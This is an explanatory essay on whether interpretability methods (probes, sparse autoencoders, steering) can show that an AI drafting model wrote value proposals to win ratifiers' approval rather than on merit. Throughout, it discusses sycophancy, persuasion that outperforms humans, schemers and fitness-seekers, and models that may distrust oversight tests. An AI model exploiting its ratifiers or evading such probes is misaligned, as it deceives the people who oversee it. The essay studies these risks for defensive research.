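# Can Interpretability Show That an AI Wrote Its Value Proposals to Win Approval?

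## What does a drafting model do, and why look inside it?

A large language model is a program that produces text, and its developer has to decide which values that text should reflect. In Constitutional AI, one widely used method, the developer writes a "constitution" of principles in ordinary language and trains the model on it in two stages. The model learns first from answers it has revised to fit the principles, and then from a reward that favours answers that fit them better. Because the values are written down, people can read and argue with them. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) gives this as its reason for focusing governance on the document rather than the training pipeline.

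In some designs, an AI called a *drafting model* writes candidate principles for the document, and the *ratifiers*, the people whose endorsement decides whether a proposal takes effect, accept or reject them. If the ratifiers' approval also shapes the model, the model may learn what sways them, which can differ from what is good. Interpretability researchers study the numbers that a network computes on its way to an answer, and they might be able to use those numbers to tell whether a draft came from what sways the ratifiers or from what is good.

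### Why have an AI write the proposals?

People can write principles themselves. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment by the developer Anthropic in which a thousand people contributed suggestions through an online platform and the researchers reduced these to 75 principles. This becomes laborious as more people take part. An AI mediator can combine hundreds or thousands of opinions, more than any human facilitator could, but *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants must still read, write and return, so human attention is the limit. Having a model write the principles and people only vote on them saves a good deal of that attention.

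The vote also appears to leave the final decision with people. Beltoft and colleagues argue that authors alone cannot make a constitution legitimate. They follow the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a norm is legitimate only if everyone affected could agree to it in free and reasoned discussion. They also distinguish consulting people from giving them binding authority, and ratification gives them binding authority when it is done properly.

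Two recent projects come close to this arrangement. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword people's stated reasons and values as general principles, then grouped similar principles, summarised each group and kept the summaries that scored highest. Half of the ten principles in the final constitution were chosen for how well they predicted which of two answers human annotators had preferred. The team stresses that such scores are not an expression of support, and that stakeholders should still discuss and ratify the result.

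OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the other project. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked sample answers to sensitive prompts. In the automated version of the process, a reasoning model looked for places where those rankings departed from the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The model then proposed amendments and kept those that raised agreement with the participants. OpenAI's internal reviewers decided what to adopt, and the company acknowledges that it did not check the final proposals with the participants. Neither project put the model's clauses to a binding vote and trained the model on the outcome, so evidence about that full process has to come from related systems.

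Bell and colleagues showed 51 people their constitution beside one from an earlier method, and 41 preferred the new one for personal use. When another 50 people rated principles from both documents one at a time, the preference disappeared. The full set of principles may have had merit that no single principle had, and many respondents did mention safety and fairness, but whoever assembles the set still influences the vote.

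### Three routes from approval to draft

Training is the most familiar way a model could come to write for approval. A *grader*, which can be a person, a program or another model, scores each draft, and training adjusts the network to make high-scoring text more likely. Human scores are expensive, so developers often train a *reward model* to imitate them and use it as the grader. This procedure doesn't separate the part of a score that reflects merit from the part that reflects flattery or a soothing phrase.

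In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to win simulated elections. A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, even though the models were explicitly instructed to stay truthful. These results come from simulated voters and campaign texts competing for the same votes. A citizens' panel reading one draft at leisure involves less competitive pressure, so the figures should not be applied to it unchanged.

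Selection is the second route: write many drafts and keep the best received. *Artificial Influence* (2023) compares this to employing a team of speechwriters and choosing whichever speech is likeliest to influence the audience. A toy calculation shows how much the choosing does by itself. Let the approval of a draft be

$$a = m + s,$$

where $m$ is its merit and $s$ is everything else that moves the ratifiers, and suppose that the two vary independently from draft to draft along bell curves of equal width. Keep the best of sixteen drafts by $a$. On average the winner beats a typical draft by about 1.25 standard deviations of merit, which is good, and by the same amount of $s$. If $s$ varies twice as widely as $m$, four fifths of the gain in approval comes from $s$. The program that wrote the drafts needs no idea that the ratifiers exist.

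The remaining route is prediction. A system can estimate how each ratifier would vote and use those estimates to choose or shape the text before anyone votes.

These routes leave traces in different places, which affects whether interpretability can find them. Training changes the drafting model. Selection can happen entirely outside it, so the published drafts could drift towards whatever wins approval even if a perfect reading of the model's internal activity revealed nothing wrong. Prediction may sit in a separate component that engineers can inspect directly, or a capable model may do it silently while it writes, which is the hardest kind to see from outside. Real systems combine the routes, and the best-studied example uses all three.

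### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to help small groups find common ground on political questions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) states its goal as "maximizing group approval ratings". One round takes about 15 minutes and goes as follows.

1. Around five people each write a short private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
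2. A language model reads the opinions and writes sixteen candidate "group statements".
3. A second, smaller model, the personalised reward model, takes one person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the candidates. It does this for every member of the group.
4. A voting rule, the Schulze method, combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The rule keeps near-identical candidates from splitting the vote.
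5. The people see several statements produced this way, rank them for real, and write criticisms of the one that comes top.
6. The machine runs again with the criticisms added, the people rank the new statements, and finally they choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The reward model learned from earlier participants' rankings. The researchers broke each ranking into pairs and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores. If $r_i(A)$ is the score that the model assigns to statement $A$ for person $i$, then the predicted chance that person $i$ prefers $A$ to $B$ is

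$$P_i(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i(A) - r_i(B))}}.$$

The system infers what people would support instead of asking them. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) contrasts this with systems that elicit support directly. The statement-writing model could also have learned to seek approval in training, because the researchers tuned it on statements that earlier groups had rated highly.

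For the main comparison, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups and trained one member of each as a mediator, promising a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The mediators were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine outperforms the best human mediators. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected the ratings. Its lead in endorsement remained after controlling for length, but length is an example of a feature that can affect approval without making a statement better.

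*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, reports that when the original team removed components one by one, the simulated election contributed most to the statements that people endorsed highly. The small reward model also predicted preferences better than a much larger general-purpose model of the time, mainly because it was trained on people's rankings from the task.

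None of this means that the Habermas Machine flatters people. Outside raters found its statements clearer, more informative and more logical than the human ones. After the round of criticism, its statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.36, more than their average share of 29%. Equality by Lot's *Nobel prize winning AI technology creates the “Habermas machine”* (2024) reprints Michael Henry Tessler's remark to the press that the model "was not trained to be persuasive but to act as a mediator". Aiming for maximum endorsement does not by itself ensure that a model mediates rather than persuades, but the task helped, because people are good judges of whether a statement reflects their own opinion.

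A proposal about how an AI ought to behave is harder to judge, since its merit may depend on consequences that no one ratifying it has seen. The machine does no fact-checking, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. In their follow-up, Tessler and colleagues warn that once a statement condenses a thousand opinions, nobody can easily check it, and there is a greater risk of rewarding behaviour that only appears desirable. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that critics of such systems repeatedly argue that endorsement is an insufficient measure of deliberation, and that participants must be able to trace and contest how a system represents what they said.

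### How persuasive can a model be?

The worry matters because AI systems can be very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems and human persuaders argued for policy positions or asked for donations. The AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters, who had picked the issues and had eight hours of paid preparation on average. The advantage came from the volume of text the AI systems produced, and an AI limited to human message length and typing speed only tied with debaters who had trained against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well whether or not the claims were accurate. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share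 of false claims (a correlation of 0.05).

The AI systems in these experiments were told to persuade people, and did so in live chat. A value proposal is a short, fixed text, so a drafting model would lose most of the advantage of being able to say more. It would regain that advantage if it also wrote the supporting case or answered the panel's questions. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the effect on attitudes shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. This decline is less reassuring for ratification than for politics in general, because a vote still stands after the persuasion behind it has worn off.

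### Why reading the draft may not be enough

Take an invented case. A citizens' panel has to decide how an AI adviser should treat the interests of people not yet born. The drafting model has the members' written opinions, several of which mention household bills, and it proposes this clause:

> The assistant should point out when a plan would leave later generations worse off, and should not ask today's families to carry an unfair share of the burden.

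The panel decides by majority vote. The model may have written the second half of the clause because fairness to the living is a real consideration that a good principle should include. Or it may represent the panel as anxious about money, and may have learned from past approval that a reassuring phrase wins votes, even one as vague as "unfair share". The wording is the same in both cases. The people with the most at stake cannot sit on the panel, so a vote cannot settle whether everyone affected would agree.

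When ratifiers judge well, they approve a draft because it is good, so a model that aims at merit and one that aims at approval write the same text. Their drafts differ only where the ratifiers err, so the ratifiers will not notice that the approval-seeking draft is worse. In experiments, models trained on human feedback have misled the evaluators who graded them.

Outsiders can do better than the panel. An ethicist might object that "unfair share" gives the assistant no guidance, and outsiders could learn more by seeing what the model writes for a panel with different worries. If a single clause is good, the model's reasons for writing it may not matter. But a drafting model writes many clauses for many panels, and a habit of pleasing them that did no harm with careful judges will do harm with careless ones. An expert's verdict on one text is weak evidence about whether the model has that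 habit.

### What researchers can read and change inside a model

A model splits text into words or pieces of words and turns each piece into a list of numbers, often thousands long. Each layer of the network then recomputes these lists, mixing in information from earlier in the text, and the model uses the final result to choose the next word. The intermediate numbers are the model's *activations*. Unlike its weights, which are set during training, the model computes its activations afresh for every text. If the drafting model's picture of the panel as worried about bills influences the clause, some trace of that picture has to pass through the activations while the model writes.

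Any such list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a property of the text often corresponds roughly to a direction in that space. For example, in the Habermas Machine study, Tessler and colleagues used a separate program to turn each opinion into 768 numbers. They then drew a line from a sentence disagreeing with the proposal to a sentence agreeing with it, and measured where each opinion fell along the line. The positions matched people's own ratings of their stance fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64. In their follow-up, they call for "interpretability tools" to monitor AI mediators and give this analysis as an example. However, the analysis examines finished text using numbers from a different program, while interpretability in the stricter sense applies similar geometry to the activations of the model that did the writing.

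A *linear probe* is the simplest tool of that kind. To build one for the panel's worries, a researcher would collect many prompts, some describing readers who fear higher bills and some describing readers who do not, and record the activations $h$ that each produces. A fitting procedure then finds weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that the score

$$w \cdot h + b$$

comes out high for the first group and low for the second. Run on new activations, the probe gives a reading of the same property. A good score shows that the information is present in a form that is easy to extract. It leaves open whether the model uses the information, and the probe may have latched on to something that merely accompanies the property, such as the word "bills" in the prompt.

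A probe finds only what the researcher thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) starts without a chosen property. It is a second network, which learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few ingredients from a very large stock:

$$h \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_n d_n.$$

Each $d_j$ is a fixed direction, and each $f_j$ measures how strongly that ingredient, or "feature", is active. Training penalises both rebuilding errors and the use of many features at once, so nearly all the $f_j$ are zero for any given text. Researchers then read the passages where a feature is most active and label it, perhaps as "reader worried about cost". The label is a guess by a person or another model, and the rebuilding is never exact, so the SAE may leave out something that matters.

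Probes and SAEs only read. *Steering* intervenes: while the model is writing, a researcher adds a multiple of some direction $v$ to the activations,

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

or removes whatever part of $h$ lies along it, and compares the new output with the old. Suppose that the researcher removes the direction for "panel worried about bills" and the phrase about an unfair share vanishes from the clause, while the rest stays intact and removing other directions of similar size has no such effect. That would be decent evidence that the phrase depended on the model's picture of the panel. An honest drafter who had listened to the panel would show the same dependence, however, so the experiment could not yet convict the model of exploiting its ratifiers.

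## What separates understanding one's judges from exploiting them?

A drafter who knew nothing about the panel would do the job badly. In the invented case, several panel members worry about household bills. A good drafter would want to know this, because the cost of living matters and because anxious readers may mistake a clause about later generations for a plan to make them pay more. *Ratifier modelling*, the model's internal representation of what its ratifiers believe, like, fear or will approve, is therefore part of the work. The concern is *ratifier exploitation*, which means using that representation to win approval through features that give no reason to think the proposal is good, while making the proposal worse.

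People who study *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to accommodate a user at the expense of sound judgement, have encountered the same distinction. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats deference to a user as one way of revising answers in response to new information, which models ought to do. On this account, the fault is giving an unsupported assertion more weight than it warrants. The paper also warns that interventions against sycophancy may make a model less responsive to context in general. A developer who deleted the drafting model's picture of the panel might well make the model less responsive to what the panel tells it.

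It is harder to say how much weight the judges' opinions warrant. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) counts agreement as sycophantic only if the model would have answered differently had the user not stated a belief. This rule suits multiple-choice questions, but a panel's opinions are supposed to change the draft, so the rule would label any drafter who took them into account sycophantic. *BASIL* (2025) treats a stated belief as evidence and measures the excess shift by comparing how far a model's estimate moves when the user holds the belief with how far it moves when a third party does. A similar comparison might work here. Researchers would tell the drafting model that a panel with no vote is worried about bills, then tell it that the voting panel is, and check whether "unfair share" appears only for the voters. A difference wouldn't by itself show exploitation, since a drafter may properly explain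 more to the people who have to read the clause.

Some theories treat approval as more than evidence that a value is right. For Habermas, agreement is part of what makes a norm legitimate, and ideal-observer theories hold that the right thing is whatever a fully informed, impartial judge would approve. If something like that is correct, a model that works out what people would endorse is working on nearly the right problem. But the people in these theories are well informed and have thought the matter over, so a model that has learned only what tired judges will approve has solved a different problem.

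### Three claims, and the evidence for each

A researcher who reports that a drafting model "knows what its judges want" could be making any of three claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. *Presence*: information about the ratifiers is in the model's activations.
2. *Influence*: that information causes features of the draft.
3. *Override*: it causes them against the model's own assessment of merit.

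A probe can easily show that a model's internal states contain information about its judges' preferences. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports that a linear probe picked the reply people preferred in about 61% of held-out pairs, although nobody had trained the underlying model to score replies. Guessing gets 50%, so the signal is weak, but it should be much clearer in a drafting model that has the panel's written opinions in its prompt.

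Even if a probe recovered the judges' preferences from an AI's activations, that wouldn't show that the AI used them to write its proposals. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) set up tasks in which a certain linguistic property could not help the model, and probes recovered the property from the activations anyway. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), one reason is that activations may hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

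Presence does matter when something doesn't show in the text. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied three proposed modes of sycophancy across 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier that saw only the models' text told the modes apart 57.8% of the time, while the internal representations separated perfectly from the fourteenth layer on. (Perfect separation is less impressive than it sounds unless it holds for situations the classifier was not fitted to, because in thousands of dimensions a flat boundary can split almost any 948 points in almost any way.) So two drafts that read alike could have different internal origins, though those origins may not differ in the way that matters here.

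Showing that a property influences a model's behaviour requires an intervention, such as the steering experiment that removes the panel's worries. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a more thorough version, in which the researcher erases every direction that probes can use to read the property and, as a control, erases the same number of random directions. The researcher should also predict beforehand which way the behaviour will move. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, cites interventions in which only some of the properties that probes found affected the model's behaviour.

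Even a real causal effect is easy to mislabel. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, re-examined components that an ordinary search had picked out as "moral" in 14 open-weight models. Most of the SAE features responded much more to the word "morally" in the prompt than to what the prompt was about. Their remedy is to use pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect. This would also catch a probe that was responding to the word "bills", if both prompts contained that word and differed only in whether anyone was worried.

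Showing override requires the most evidence because a researcher must also measure how good the model thinks each draft is. One possible measure is what *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) calls a *default belief*, a stance that the model states consistently in its ordinary assistant role when it has no incentive to lie. The study sampled five answers to each question to check consistency. A researcher could likewise have the drafting model assess the clause many times, with and without the soothing phrase, when no panel is involved. Evidence of override would be a case in which the model consistently rates the plainer clause higher, writes the soothing one for the panel, and returns to the plainer one when the researcher removes the model's representation of the panel's worries.

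Researchers have reported something like this for facts. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites earlier work that traced sycophancy to late layers of the network, where models override learned factual knowledge to agree with the user. The researchers in such work know the right answer, but nobody has a set of known right answers about how to treat people not yet born.

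### Three drafts and one weight

A toy calculation shows why the override claim is so hard to settle from the drafts alone. Suppose that the model has three candidate clauses. Draft A is clear and demanding, B has the soothing phrase, and C is a compromise. The model gives each a score out of ten for merit, $m$, and another for the approval it predicts, $a$. It then picks the draft with the highest value of

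$$S = w\,a + (1 - w)\,m,$$

where $w$ is the weight it puts on approval.

| Draft | Merit | Predicted approval | Combined score $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | $8 - 2w$ |
| B | 6 | 9 | $6 + 3w$ |
| C | 7 | 7 | $7$ |

A beats B as long as $8 - 2w > 6 + 3w$, which means $w < 0.4$. Above 0.4 the model picks B. It never picks C, because at the crossover A and B both score 7.2. (A drafter that did pick C would be following some other rule, such as choosing the draft whose worse score is highest.) In general the crossover between a better draft and a more popular one is

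$$w^* = \frac{\Delta m}{\Delta m + \Delta a},$$

the merit given up divided by the merit given up plus the approval gained. One choice only places $w$ on one side of a line, but choices between many pairs of drafts with different gaps could narrow it down.

If the predicted approval is instead 9, 6 and 7, the panel prefers the drafts in order of merit, and draft A wins at every value of $w$. A developer who tests a drafting model on easy questions with a sensible panel therefore learns almost nothing about $w$.

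A worse problem is that the merit column holds the model's own scores. A model that puts no weight on approval but wrongly rates B at 9 for merit will also pick B. Outside experts can establish that B is the worse draft, but not whether the model picked it by honest mistake or to win votes. An internal reading could help distinguish the two if it can recover the model's merit scores.

### The human simulator and the direct translator

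*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a general version of that difficulty. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose the sequence whose predicted video looks best. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a convincing fake in its place. To predict the video correctly, the AI has to represent the theft somewhere, so people would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there.

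They train a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" For training they use cases simple enough for people to be confident of the answer. Two quite different reporters would do perfectly on those cases:

- The *direct translator* looks up what the AI itself represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
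- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and answers with that.

When people judge correctly, their beliefs match the facts, so the two reporters, the human simulator and the direct translator, give the same answers. Their answers differ when the fake diamond is good enough to fool people, which is when the answer matters. Labeling mistakes in the training cases make the problem worse, because the human simulator reproduces them and training penalizes the direct translator for being right.

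The same two reporters are possible for a drafting model. A probe trained on clauses that everyone agrees are good or bad may learn to read either the model's assessment of merit or its prediction of what people would call good. The training clauses can't show which one the probe learned, for the same reason that the easy drafts couldn't reveal $w$.

Christiano and colleagues consider several remedies and find a way for each to fail. One of them, comparing answers across near-identical cases, seems especially natural here. If two clauses contain the same loophole, obvious in one and buried in the other, a reporter that flags only the obvious one is probably simulating the panel. But a sufficiently capable reporter could learn to give consistent answers too. This is a worst-case argument about powerful systems, so the comparison may still be useful on present ones.

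Simple cases offer some encouraging evidence. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes on the middle layers could usually still recover the right answer. On a standard measure of how well a score separates true from false, the best method closed 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those in the probe's training set. But the experimenters had planted the errors and could check the answers. The simulator problem also arises in ordinary laboratory conditions. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) concedes that probes for truth are probably picking up the overlap between what is true and what people widely accept, because models learn from text that people wrote.

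Value proposals are harder still. Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to "narrow" questions, whose answers would be unambiguous to anyone who understood what was happening. They put both "How good are the consequences of action A?" and whether something one wouldn't approve of has influenced one's decision well outside that limit. A ratifier would want to know more or less those two things. A reporter that worked only for narrow questions could still help by answering factual questions about a clause, such as whether the adviser would ever act differently because of the words "unfair share".

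### What if the model has no separate idea of "good"?

The model may have no merit column to recover, although the argument so far has assumed that it does. A language model learns the word "good" from people's use of it, and its developers then train it on people's approval. It may represent only what people would approve, in which case the direct translator and the human simulator would give the same answers. The override claim would then be neither true nor false of the model, because the model would have no separate assessment of merit for approval to override.

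*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a precedent for this worry in Delphi, a model trained on 1.75 million moral judgements, mostly from educated American crowd workers. Critics objected that its makers presented it as a source of moral judgement when it had learned to describe those workers' judgements.

Several findings about model internals make the objection more plausible. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, had a model support or oppose 175 value statements and found the main direction along which its activations varied. Positions along this direction correlated at 0.964 with positions along one for pleasant and unpleasant words, and at 0.995 with positions along one for true and false claims about alphabetical order. If "good" and "true" share an axis, a representation of what the panel would like could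 easily share it too. Steering the model along the axis also made it generate false justifications for its answers, such as that "i" comes before "h" to justify putting "ice" before "house". The drafting model's explanation of why a clause is good is therefore poor evidence of whether it has an independent view.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, raise a different difficulty, which is that it may be unclear whose assessment a probe would recover. They trained a probe to predict which of two tasks a model would choose, and steering along the probe's direction switched the model from almost always choosing one task to almost always choosing the other. The probe scored harmless tasks well above harmful ones when the model was in its ordinary assistant role, but the order flipped when a prompt gave it an evil persona. The researchers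 found no clear sign of a set of preferences underlying all the personas. A model told to draft proposals for an anxious panel may also be in a distinct role, one in which pleasing the panel registers as good, and the probe would then show no conflict.

Training on approval may also change the internal measure used to judge merit. For *The Value Axis* (2026), researchers trained 50 models to pick one favoured word each over random alternatives, and the favoured word rose along an internal direction that they interpret as value. They add that this direction may track the model's confidence in its own course rather than how desirable the word is. If years of panel votes raised soothing phrases along the same direction, a developer who measured merit after training would find that those phrases scored highly inside the model, not only in what it wrote.

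None of these experiments compared "good" with "approved by people", so none shows that the two are the same inside a model. Liga and colleagues give a reason to distinguish them. Their models used the same attention heads, the parts that carry information between words, to judge a theft, a rude remark and a risky shortcut. But when asked which standard was at stake, the models ranked the human annotators' choice first for 81 to 92% of the prompts. Removing the direction that carried this information weakened moral verdicts by only 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models tested. A model can therefore use the same parts for different kinds of evaluation and still represent separately which kind it is making, even if that representation has only a modest effect on its verdicts.

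### Two replies, and where they run out

Suppose the objection is right and "good" means nothing to the model beyond "what people would approve". People may still like a clause on first reading and reject it after living under it for a year. If the model represents both reactions, the later, reflective approval can replace merit in the table, and the arithmetic stays the same. Whatever goodness is, anyone would agree that a drafter exploits its ratifiers if it seeks their immediate approval while predicting that they will later regret it.

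Models can apparently represent what people believe separately from what is true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that a probe for what people of a past era believed pointed almost at right angles to a probe for truth, so a reading on one gives almost no information about the other. Models might similarly separate what a panel accepts today from what it would accept on reflection.

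It is unclear where the model would learn what people approve of after reflection. It learns from votes, which people cast only once, when they first see a proposal. It may therefore predict their considered judgement by predicting their immediate judgement and making a few adjustments. Specifying the ideal is hard too. Christiano and colleagues sketch one version, in which each person picks whom they would most trust to judge, perhaps themselves a day later, and that person picks the next, until a much wiser delegate gives the verdict. They accept that small errors at each step could send the chain off course. They also imagine a ten-second advertisement so well made that, five years later, a viewer decides to devote his life to paperclips and approves of that choice on reflection.

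The other reply distinguishes reasons, which bear on whether a clause is good, from triggers, which sway the vote without bearing on the clause's merit. Researchers could test for triggers by keeping a clause's content while removing its soothing sound, then keeping the sound while changing the content, and checking which one the model's predicted approval follows. There is evidence that models represent a related difference. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found that genuine agreement, sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise lay along distinct directions, and that they could strengthen or weaken each without affecting the others.

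Separating genuine agreement from sycophancy is manageable when a question has a right answer. With values, someone has to decide what counts as a reason, and that requires a view about merit, which the test was supposed to establish. The phrase "unfair share" may give one judge a reason to approve, because they take it as a promise to consider the poor, but only trigger approval in another.

One way around this is to avoid judging reasons at all. Christiano and colleagues suggest looking across many situations that seem equally acceptable beforehand, such as all the advertisements the man could have watched, and distrusting a conclusion that he reaches in only one of them. If a panel still approves when the examples, order and phrasing change, its approval is less likely to depend on a trigger. But a prejudice that everyone shares would pass this test. Good explanations may also be rare.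 If only one phrasing in twenty gets a difficult point across, the test will treat understanding as the anomaly. Christiano and colleagues recognize this problem and give the example of people who can think clearly only in the air they evolved to breathe.

The replies narrow the objection but don't defeat it. Researchers can look for a gap between what the model predicts a panel will accept now and what it predicts the panel would accept with more information, without having to find a representation of goodness itself. If they find no gap, inspection can't show override, and people will have to judge the drafts by other means.

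### Approval as an end, a means or a habit

Even a clear case of override leaves open why the model seeks votes. *Fitness-Seekers*, a theoretical essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, sorts the possible motives by how they relate to selection, the process by which training and deployment keep some patterns of behaviour and discard others. A *fitness-seeker* pursues selection, or something close to it such as reward, for its own sake, while a *schemer* pursues selection as a means to some further end. A model may also have neither motive, only a mix of drives that happen to produce high-scoring behaviour.

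A fitness-seeking drafting model wants its clauses adopted as an end in itself, while a scheming one wants them adopted for what it could later do under a constitution that contains them. Redwood Research argues that training may favour the fitness-seeker, because the schemer's additional reasoning, that approval matters only as a means to a later goal, contributes nothing during training and may disappear. The argument is speculative, and Redwood allows that neither may arise. A simpler possibility than either is that the model has learned a habit. If soothing phrases have always scored well, it may produce them without representing anyone's approval, though this leaves the ratifiers no better off.

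The essay's appendix describes an AI that believes it is a helpful assistant but has learned in training to treat whatever earns reward as what the user wants. This case would be especially difficult for interpretability, because a drafting model like that would have no conflict to detect. The essay suggests that the AI might behave better if someone convinced it that the user did not want what earned the reward.

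A well-meaning drafter can also seek approval as a means of getting good clauses adopted. If the approval scores in the table are chances of adoption, so that 6 means 60%, and a rejected clause does no good, the expected good is $0.6 \times 8 = 4.8$ for A, $0.9 \times 6 = 5.4$ for B and $0.7 \times 7 = 4.9$ for C. A drafter that cares only about doing good therefore picks B. (If a rejected clause would be replaced by one with merit above 2, the drafter should pick A.) If B's lead in approval comes from an empty phrase, picking B still exploits the judges, even though the drafter means well.

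Experimenters can measure whether a model changes its behaviour according to what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking in this sense is compatible with all of these motives except pure habit. One way to separate them would be to promise the model that the panel will adopt whatever it writes. The well-meaning drafter should then switch to A, the schemer should write whatever suits its further end, and the model that only wanted the vote would have no reason to prefer any draft. But this works only if the model believes the promise. Redwood Research raises the same problem with its "honest tests", in which developers openly offer an AI control of its reward. It warns that a model may suspect a trick, and that developers who train against the results may simply teach the model not to believe them.

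## Can a probe show what a model represents about the people it must persuade?

Using a linear probe to look for how a drafting model represents its panel takes little compute, but it is easy to build a probe that scores very well for the wrong reason.

### Building a probe

A researcher looking for the model's representation of the panel's worry about bills might start with a few hundred labelled prompts. Half would describe worried panels and half relaxed ones, with the two halves matched in topic, length and vocabulary.

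The researcher also has to choose which activations to save, usually those from one layer at one *token* (a word or piece of a word). The choice of layer matters a good deal. Vennemeyer and colleagues found separate directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement, but could not tell them apart in the early layers. The directions began to diverge around layer 10, were almost perpendicular by layer 25, and partly converged again from layer 30. A researcher who looked only at the early layers would have concluded that the model did not distinguish the two kinds of agreement. A natural choice of token is the one that marks the end of the prompt, because by then the model has processed the whole prompt.

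Fitting the probe is the easy part. The simplest recipe, which *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses as a baseline for detecting deception, is to average the activations for each group and subtract:

$$w = \mu_{\text{worried}} - \mu_{\text{relaxed}}.$$

A new activation $h$ counts as "worried" if $w \cdot h$ exceeds some threshold. The more common method, logistic regression, turns the score $w \cdot h + b$ into a probability and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities fit the labels. The Bradley–Terry model applies the same formula to a difference in scores. Logistic regression can learn to ignore directions that vary a lot for unrelated reasons, but with few examples it can also fit accidental patterns in the training set.

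The probe then has to work on panels it has not seen. Researchers often report the result as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen worried panel scores higher than a randomly chosen relaxed one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

The last comparison, which studies often skimp on, is between the probe and a classifier that sees only the text. Such a classifier might do equally well, because everything the activations contain about the panel came from the prompt. *Caught in the Act* (2025), which fitted deception probes to arguments, had GPT-4o judge the same arguments as text. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that direct comparisons between probes and monitors of this kind have given mixed results. The fairest comparison is with a text classifier trained on the same labels as the probe. A model that is only given instructions may do worse because the instructions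 don't convey exactly what the researcher means by "worried".

The wording of the prompts may matter more than any of these choices. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) analysed 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives, explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, much more than the choice of layer or training data did.

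### How a 95% result became 65%

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* shows how testing on "unseen" cases can go wrong. The study used Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a small model that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token, and a public dataset of conversations in which a person chose between two final replies. The first version of the paper reported that a small network given the model's activations picked the preferred reply 95.2% of the time and that a linear probe did so 84.5% of the time, but the latest version withdraws both numbers.

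The network had learned to favour whichever reply came first, and the test always put the preferred reply first. In a rerun, it scored 94.9% with the preferred reply first and 19.2% with it second. Scoring each pair in both orders and averaging the two results gives 64.7%.

The linear probe had a different problem. Its data contained the difference between each pair of activations twice, once as it stood and once with the sign reversed, and the random split put many of the reversed copies in the test set. The probe had in effect already seen the answers. When each pair stays wholly on one side of the split, it scores 61.5%. (The second version of the paper had made the opposite kind of mistake. It cut long conversations off at the end, where the replies were, so that 615 of the 8,000 test pairs became identical and counted as errors.)

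A simple rule based on the length of the replies and the overall size of the activations gets 52.9% on the same pairs, so the probe is picking up something else. On another fine-tuned version of the model, the probe gets 61.9% and the rule 53.2%. A small nonlinear network trained on the same pairs as the probe reaches 64.9%. These margins are real but modest. The study trained no classifier on the text itself, so tone or politeness could account for much of the signal.

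The study is about approval in general, from anonymous annotators judging everyday chat, and the model was reading replies it had not written. A probe this weak provides little evidence about a single clause, but it might still help detect a pattern across many. Suppose that one of two drafting models always writes the clause that people prefer. A probe that is right on 61.5% of pairs would favour that model in most of 25 comparisons a little under nine times in ten. That assumes the probe's mistakes are independent, but a probe that gives polite text higher scores will repeat the same mistake across comparisons.

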